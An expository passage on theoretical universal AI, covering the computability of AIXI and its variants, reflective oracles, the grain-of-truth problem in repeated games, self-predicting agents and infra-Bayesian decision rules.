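The arithmetical hierarchy ranks problems by how many alternating "there is" and "for all" quantifiers it takes to state them in terms of something a program can check. For example, a program halts if there is a number of steps after which it has stopped, and a program can check any given number of steps. Problems that can be stated with a single "there is" make up the level $\Sigma_1$. Problems that can be stated with a single "for all", such as whether a program runs forever, make up $\Pi_1$.

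Expressing that a program prints infinitely many bits takes two such statements: for all $n$, there is a step by which the program has printed $n$ bits. A problem whose formula has two alternating statements is in $\Pi_2$ if the formula begins with "for all", as this one does, and in $\Sigma_2$ if it begins with "there is". Each higher level adds one more alternating statement.

A problem belongs to $\Delta_n$ if it can be written in both $\Sigma_n$ and $\Pi_n$ form. $\Delta_1$ contains the computable problems and $\Delta_2$ the limit-computable ones. Each level above $\Delta_2$ requires the next stronger oracle described earlier.

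*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) places several versions of AIXI in this hierarchy. A policy is $\varepsilon$-optimal if its value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best after every history.

| Agent | Best policy | $\varepsilon$-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Known computable environment that never ends | $\Delta_2$ | $\Delta_1$ (computable) |
| AIXI, maximising expected total reward | $\Delta_3$ | $\Delta_2$ (limit-computable) |
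| AIXI, older definition with a finite lifetime | $\Delta_3$ | $\Delta_2$ (limit-computable) |
| AIXI, older definition with discounting | $\Delta_4$ | $\Delta_3$ |

These are upper limits. The exact policy is harder to compute than the near-optimal one because of ties. If two actions both have a value of exactly 0.5, a program might estimate them at 0.501 and 0.499 and later the reverse, so its choice could keep changing forever. An agent that accepts a slightly worse action can keep its current choice until another looks better by a fixed margin, so it eventually stops switching as the estimates converge.

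The older definition, which Hutter used for agents with an infinite future, counts only the rewards in histories that never end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives 0.01 and then 0 forever. An agent that follows this definition chooses the second action. It also has to determine which histories go on forever, which raises its level in the hierarchy. The decision rule given earlier avoids both problems by counting every reward received.

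Leike and Hutter also prove that AIXI isn't computable on any universal machine, by adapting Putnam's construction to agents. Suppose AIXI's policy were computable. Then some computable environment would give a reward of 0 as long as the agent followed that policy and 1 forever once it deviated. This environment has some positive weight, say 0.001. By the convergence theorem, AIXI's forecast of the reward from following its own policy would eventually fall below 0.001. But deviating would be worth at least 0.001, so AIXI would deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

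For near-optimal versions of AIXI, the known lower bounds on how hard they are to compute hold only for particular machines. On some machines, computing any policy close enough to AIXI's would solve the halting problem. On others, no near-optimal policy for the older discounted definition is limit-computable. The proven lower bound is weaker for the exact agent that maximises expected total reward, and it leaves open whether that agent is limit-computable.

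Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent must be at least limit-computable to guide practical research, because an ordinary computer can't approximate one that isn't. A version of AIXI that is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal meets this standard, even if $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero over time at any computable rate. Leike's thesis also gives a limit-computable agent that is weakly asymptotically optimal.

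Hutter's own computable substitute, AIXI*tl*, is designed to outperform every agent whose program has at most $l$ bits and takes at most $t$ time per step. Its computation time per action is of the order $t\cdot2^l$, or about 36 million years for programs of up to 50 bits that take one second per step. AIXI*tl* relies on a system of formal proofs, and Leike describes a choice of prior that prevents it from taking any action.

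## Agents that lie outside their own hypothesis class

AIXI's mixture contains the environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. No program can approximate AIXI's own choices in this way, so the mixture leaves out any world that contains a second AIXI, or AIXI itself. AIXI's forecasts are guaranteed to become accurate along its own path only if the true environment is in the mixture, so the guarantee doesn't apply in such a world.

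AIXI might still predict a second agent well when the environment containing that agent is outside AIXI's hypothesis class, because the regret bound holds even then. If the second agent ends up pressing one button forever, a short program describes its behavior well enough. Prediction is harder if the second agent keeps trying to predict the first, because there may be no computable model that predicts such an agent well.

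### Standing outside the world

Besides the computability problem, AIXI fits badly into a world that contains it because the model treats the agent as separate from its environment and connected to it only by actions and percepts. In their paper on embeddedness failures, Wyeth and Hutter call this Cartesian dualism and compare AIXI to someone playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, but nothing in the game can rewrite the player's mind. But a real computer is part of the world it acts on, so a power cut or a malicious program can change how it chooses.

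AIXI can represent some effects of a change to itself, because its mixture includes environments in which its actions stop having any effect after a certain event. But in these hypotheses the agent only loses its influence on the environment, and the agent itself stays the same. AIXI's decision rule takes the maximum over all its future actions, so AIXI plans as if it will go on choosing the best action forever.

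The two problems can occur separately. A robot that runs a computable program in a computable world still makes the dualist's mistake if it plans as though nothing could alter that program. Dualism would do no harm to two AIXIs that only exchanged messages from sealed rooms where nothing could damage them, but each would still lie outside the other's hypothesis class.

Michael Timothy Bennett's *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2024) criticises a related separation, between software and hardware. He argues that because a program's behaviour depends on the machine that interprets it, claims about the intelligence of the program alone can't be objective. He proposes describing the agent as part of its environment from the start. The results on badly chosen universal machines support his premise, since changing the machine can reduce AIXI's intelligence score almost to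 zero. I'm less sure that his proposal removes the problem, because someone still has to choose how to describe the environment.

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed several degrees of embeddedness in 2012. Wyeth and Hutter describe the most extreme version as one in which the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. They accept that this version seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

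### The grain of truth problem

Game theorists encountered the computability problem before AIXI existed. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat the same game forever, each using the best strategy given their beliefs about the others. They assumed that every player's beliefs give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, a condition they called a grain of truth. They proved that such players eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

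*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) explains why this condition is hard to meet. The class of strategies must be large, and it must also contain the best replies of players who believe that everyone else uses a strategy from the class.

One of Kalai and Lehrer's examples achieves this for a small class. Two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. The strategy $g_t$ cooperates for $t$ rounds and then defects forever, but if either player defects earlier, it defects from the next round on. The strategy $g_\infty$ cooperates until either player defects.

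A player who believes that the other uses one of these strategies knows that any defection will lead to endless defection, to which the best reply is to defect too. The player only has to choose when to defect first, and every choice is one of the strategies in the class. For example, the best reply to $g_{10}$ is $g_9$, which earns 4 instead of 3 in round 10 and the same as $g_{10}$ in every other round. The class therefore contains a best reply for each player, whatever weights the players start with.

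Larger classes are much harder to handle. The class of all strategies contains every best reply, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give each strategy positive weight. The computable strategies are countable, but an argument like Putnam's shows that a player whose prior includes all of them generally has no computable best reply.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains why adding the missing strategies to the class doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose we add the first player's missing strategy to the second player's hypotheses. The second player's predictions change, and so does its best reply, which may now be missing from the first player's hypotheses. Adding that reply changes the first player's strategy, and so on.

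The game of matching pennies shows a problem that a solution must overcome. Two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins 1 if the coins match, and the second wins 1 if they differ. Suppose that both strategies are deterministic and each player gives the other's strategy positive probability. Each player then learns to predict the other's coin, so each would eventually win nearly every round. This is impossible because each round has only one winner.

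The players therefore have to randomise. But a player who maximises expected reward randomises only between actions with exactly the same value, so a solution has to produce exact ties.

### An oracle that answers questions about its own users

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015. Unlike a halting oracle, a reflective oracle answers questions about the machines that consult it.

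A query asks whether a machine $T$ that can toss coins, given an input $x$ and access to the oracle, outputs a 1 with probability greater than a fraction $p$. For each $T$ and $x$ there must be a number $q$ such that the oracle answers yes if $p<q$ and no if $p>q$. If $p=q$, it may answer at random, with any bias.

If $T$ always outputs a 0 or a 1, then $q$ is the probability that it outputs a 1. If $T$ might run forever, $q$ can take a range of values. For example, if $T$ outputs a 1 with probability 0.5, a 0 with probability 0.2, and otherwise runs forever, then $q$ can be any number from 0.5 to 0.8. The oracle divides the missing probability of 0.3 between the two outputs, which turns a semimeasure into a proper measure.

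A machine can be designed to contradict the oracle. It queries the oracle about whether the machine's probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no.

| Oracle's answer | Machine's probability of a 1 | Is the answer allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 0 | No, because 0 is less than 1/2 |
| Always no | 1 | No, because 1 is greater than 1/2 |
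| Yes half the time | 1/2 | Yes, because $p=q$ |

A fixed answer makes itself false, but a fair coin toss gives the machine a probability of exactly 1/2, and at exactly 1/2 the oracle may toss a coin. If the machine asks about 1/3 instead, the oracle has to say yes two thirds of the time. A machine can still find $q$ to any precision by asking about 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. But it can't determine whether $q$ is exactly equal to a given fraction, because one random answer looks like any other, so it can't base a contradiction on that. (The prices in logical induction avoid contradiction in a similar way.)

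Each machine's output may depend on answers about many others, so it isn't obvious that one set of answers can be right about every machine at once. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that such a set exists, but their fixed-point argument gave no way to find it. In 2016 Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable.

A program can compute a reflective oracle in the limit by searching through finite tables that give approximate answers to the first few queries. Running the machines for longer can expose a mistake in a table. For example, a table might put a machine's probability of outputting a 1 below 1/2 when the search has already found that it is at least 0.6. The program can never confirm that a table is correct, because a mistake may appear later, so it keeps the first table that hasn't failed and tries to extend it. Since a reflective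 oracle exists, there is a table of every size that never fails. The answers to each query therefore converge, as limit-computability requires.

The class of machines with a reflective oracle contains its own universal predictor, which is true of no level of the arithmetical hierarchy. Putnam's construction doesn't rule this out. Suppose a machine uses its oracle to check whether the predictor assigns probability above 1/2 to the next bit being 1, then outputs the opposite bit. This machine is one of the predictor's hypotheses, so the convergence theorem makes the predictor's total squared error finite with probability 1. Whenever the predictor's probability differs from 1/2, the machine's output is certain and the error is at least 1/2, so this can happen only finitely often. From some point on, the predictor's probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle's random answer determines the bit.

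The class contains every computable measure but not every limit-computable one. If the oracle is limit-computable, the universal predictor is too, so a machine with a halting oracle can construct a sequence that the predictor fails to predict.

### Players who share an oracle

An agent can also use the oracle to choose between actions. Suppose it values one action at 0.7 and another at 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. Wyeth and colleagues construct a machine that outputs the first action with probability

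$$\tfrac12(0.7-0.4+1)=0.65,$$

and the agent asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2. A yes means that the first action is better. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer at random, but then either action is best. An ordinary program that only estimates the two values can't settle such ties.

The best reply to any opponents in the class is therefore also in the class. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used this in 2016 to construct a class of environments that includes those containing other agents of the same kind. An agent that uses the oracle and replaces AIXI's class of environments with this one is called reflective AIXI. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein also proved that agents using Thompson sampling converge to near-best replies in any computable game, with probability approaching 1, even if the agents don't know the rules or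 that other players exist.

Wyeth and colleagues point out that this left Kalai and Lehrer's original problem open, because Thompson sampling adds exploration that a Bayesian player wouldn't choose, while Kalai and Lehrer's players only maximise expected reward. Wyeth and colleagues construct a mixture over the class of all strategies that machines with the oracle can carry out, and show that the mixture and the best replies to it are also in this class. In a known, computable, repeated game, players with these beliefs eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care mainly about the next round will therefore choose heads and tails with nearly equal probability.

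The weights $2^{-K}$ make the mixture harder to construct because they add up to less than 1 and no program can calculate the shortfall. Wyeth and colleagues use a machine that has access to its own description. The machine queries the oracle for the probability it has already assigned to the history, then divides by that to get its next prediction. The oracle supplies the missing probability. For Thompson sampling, they require weights that add up to 1, since an agent can't draw an environment from the shortfall.

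The result seems to conflict with a theorem by the economist John Nachbar. He proved that in games like matching pennies, no class of strategies can meet four conditions at once:

- Players learn to predict one another.
- Simple changes to a strategy, such as swapping the names of the actions, give another strategy in the class.
- Every player has a near-best reply in the class.
- For every randomised strategy, the class contains a deterministic one that always picks an action to which the randomised strategy gives more than some fixed probability.

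Strategies with a reflective oracle violate the last condition. One such strategy queries the oracle at step $t$ about what the $t$th machine on a list would do, and then does the opposite. The list includes every deterministic strategy in the class. If a deterministic strategy is seventh on the list, then at step 7 it picks an action that the contrary strategy never takes at that step.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young found another obstacle. If a small random real number is added to each payoff in matching pennies, exact ties have probability zero, so players who maximise expected reward don't randomise and can't all learn to predict one another. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class doesn't allow arbitrary real payoffs, and that the oracle can assign the missing probability so that two values are exactly equal. The reply is valid, but it shows how much the result depends on computability,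 because almost every real number is uncomputable and Foster and Young's random payoffs therefore fall outside the theorem with probability 1.

A more serious limitation is that all the players must use the same oracle. Reflective oracles can differ in how they answer at ties and what they do with missing probability. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify for separate players, but suggest it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. The agents also have unlimited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter still think the approach is underappreciated, partly because reflective AIXI has an anytime algorithm, whereas AIXI without an error allowance may not be limit-computable.

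### Predicting one's own actions

Reflective AIXI's hypothesis class includes a world that contains agents like itself, but it still treats its own actions as inputs from outside. Wyeth and Hutter examine a more direct change, which they call joint AIXI, that applies the Solomonoff prior to the whole history of actions and percepts, as if one program generated both. To evaluate an action, it conditions on having taken that action and predicts what comes next.

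An action can then count as evidence about which hypothesis is true. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight. Under one, the agent goes left with probability 0.9 and gets a reward of 1 whichever way it goes. Under the other, it goes left with probability 0.1 and always gets 0. AIXI expects a reward of 0.5 from either action. Joint AIXI expects 0.9 if it goes left and 0.1 if it goes right, so it goes left, although neither hypothesis lets the action affect the reward. Philosophers call this evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by the outcome to expect given that it is taken, whereas causal decision theory counts only the action's effects.

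Joint AIXI's own choices are uncomputable, so they don't come from any of its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, where an adversary picks the actions. In the simplest environment they could find, each action is a single bit and the reward equals that bit. The theorem on copied bits implies that, for some sequence of actions, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the correct reward doesn't converge to 1, and the probability it assigns to the whole series of rewards tends to zero. AIXI's ordinary mixture keeps the probability of the whole series above a positive constant, because this environment is one of its hypotheses.

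Normalising the prior also helps here. If the environment is deterministic and its next percept is computable from the history, the probability that the normalised predictor assigns to the correct percept converges to 1, whatever the actions are. It is an open question whether normalising also helps in environments that involve chance.

Nobody knows whether the failure matters for an agent that picks its own actions, since joint AIXI may never produce the adversary's sequence. Whether joint AIXI learns to act well in reasonable environments is also unknown.

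Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps separate mixtures over environments and over its own possible policies. For each available action, it estimates the reward from taking that action now and then behaving as its self-model predicts. It picks the action with the highest estimate instead of searching for the best plan. It chooses the same way at later steps, so the self-model can learn to predict these improvements.

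Catt and colleagues gave conditions under which Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's. One condition is that the policies Self-AIXI considers include its own. They didn't construct a class of policies that meets this condition, but Wyeth and colleagues did, using reflective oracles.

But another of the conditions can fail. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that Self-AIXI with a Solomonoff prior on a suitable universal machine may never approach the best policy, even when its hypotheses include the truth. The same holds for agents that plan any fixed number of steps ahead.

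For example, suppose an agent can either stay where it is and earn 0.3 per step, or open a door. Once the door is open, going in earns 1 at every later step, and turning back earns 0 forever. The agent knows these rewards, but its self-model gives only a 10 per cent chance that it would go in. It therefore values opening the door at about 0.1 per step and stays where it is. It would go in if it reached the open door, but it never gets there, so it never learns this. An agent that planned both steps together would open the door.

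### Agents as parts of a universe

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes agents that predict their own actions and have a grain of truth. Each agent uses a single mixture over universes, and each universe is a program that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. Because the true universe includes the agent, the hypothesis class must contain universes with agents that use the same mixture.

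The framework can use an ordinary reflective oracle for this, but the paper also introduces an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. Its oracle answers questions about one particular mixture, such as whether the mixture assigns a probability above $p$ to the next bit being 1. The mixture's components are machines that can consult the same oracle. The paper proves that such an oracle exists, though it might not be unique.

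The new oracle doesn't divide up the missing probability, so the mixture stays closer to Solomonoff's. But all agents have to use the same prior, and a machine must fix a limit on its oracle calls before each output bit. This limit rules out planning over an infinite future, so the agents look further ahead and calculate values more precisely as time passes.

Predicting oneself together with the world changes how similar agents treat each other. Suppose two copies of an agent play the earlier prisoner's dilemma once, and each thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the other will make the same choice. An evidential reasoner compares

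$$0.9\times3+0.1\times0=2.7\quad\text{for cooperating,}\qquad 0.9\times1+0.1\times4=1.3\quad\text{for defecting,}$$

so it cooperates. With these payoffs, it would do so whenever the chance of a matching choice was above two thirds. A causal reasoner would defect, because defecting earns one point more whatever the other copy does.

The Solomonoff prior favours correlations between an agent and the rest of its universe because programs can share code. If an agent's program needs 500 bits, a second copy might add only 10 bits, while an unrelated program of the same complexity would add another 500. The copy would then have $2^{490}$ times as much weight as any one such unrelated program. A copy is therefore far more likely than it would be if the agent's program gave no information about the rest of the universe, though the agent needn't expect to meet one, since there are vastly more unrelated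 programs.

In this framework, agents with a grain of truth converge to what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent's policy is nearly optimal according to its own beliefs, but those beliefs can still be wrong about actions it never takes. A new form of the dogmatic prior is also possible, in which an agent believes that merely deviating from its usual policy would be strong evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards. The paper proves that for any deterministic policy and environment, some beliefs make that policy the best response.

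The paper compares its agents to foundation models, large neural networks that can also predict both actions and observations in one sequence. But foundation models learn by gradient descent on large data sets, which isn't exact Bayesian updating, and it remains an open problem whether this method can produce reliable forecasts of a changing world.

### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

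All these constructions enlarge the hypothesis class until it contains the true environment. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, does not require this. A hypothesis can be a set of environments that share some feature, with no probabilities assigned to anything else. For instance, the set might contain every environment in which each even bit copies the bit before it, whatever the odd bits are. The true environment only has to belong to the set, so it can be uncomputable, and the agent never has to describe it fully.

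The agent judges a policy by its worst expected reward within each set. With sets $C_1, C_2,\ldots$ and weights $w_1,w_2,\ldots$, it chooses the policy that maximises

$$\sum_i w_i\,\min_{\mu\in C_i} V_\mu^\pi.$$

For a single set, this is the pessimistic rule that the Choquet integral gave for semimeasures.

In matching pennies, one hypothesis could be that the opponent may do anything except see the player's coin in advance. Any fixed sequence of heads and tails has a worst-case reward of 0, because some opponent always counters it. Tossing a fair coin guarantees an average of 1/2 per round, so the agent randomises. The agent doesn't need an exact tie, a shared oracle or any model of the opponent's reasoning, and the guarantee holds even if the opponent is AIXI.

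However, the guarantee may be far below what the agent could achieve. Against an opponent who always shows heads, an agent with only this hypothesis keeps tossing coins and earns 1/2, although showing heads would earn the first player 1. The agent can do better only if it also has a narrower hypothesis that describes the opponent's habit, and if it can learn that habit without falling into a trap.

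Learning is also more complicated, because updating each distribution in a set separately can make an agent abandon its plan. Suppose a third of the balls in an urn are red, and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent gets 1. Otherwise, the agent hears that it isn't yellow, bets on red or black, and gets 1 if the bet is right.

| Bet | Worst case before the draw | Worst case after hearing "not yellow" |
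|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 2/3 | 0 |

If the agent plans before the draw to bet on black, its chance of winning is exactly 2/3, because it wins on black or yellow, which together make up two thirds of the urn. If it plans to bet on red, its chance might be only 1/3, because there might be no yellow balls. Once it hears that the ball isn't yellow, it can no longer win on yellow, and there might be no black balls, so it would switch to red.

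Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this by recording, for each distribution, the expected reward from the case that didn't happen. A distribution with few black balls has many yellow ones, and its record includes the reward for yellow, so black is still valued at 2/3 and red at 1/3. The agent keeps to its plan, but its beliefs now depend on its payoffs. Unlike a Bayesian, it can't update on the data before deciding what it wants, because updating requires knowing what it would have wanted in situations that never arose.

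Someone still has to choose the sets and their weights. A very narrow set may exclude the true environment. A set of all possible environments includes it, but then every policy has a worst-case reward of 0, so the rule gives no basis for choosing between them.
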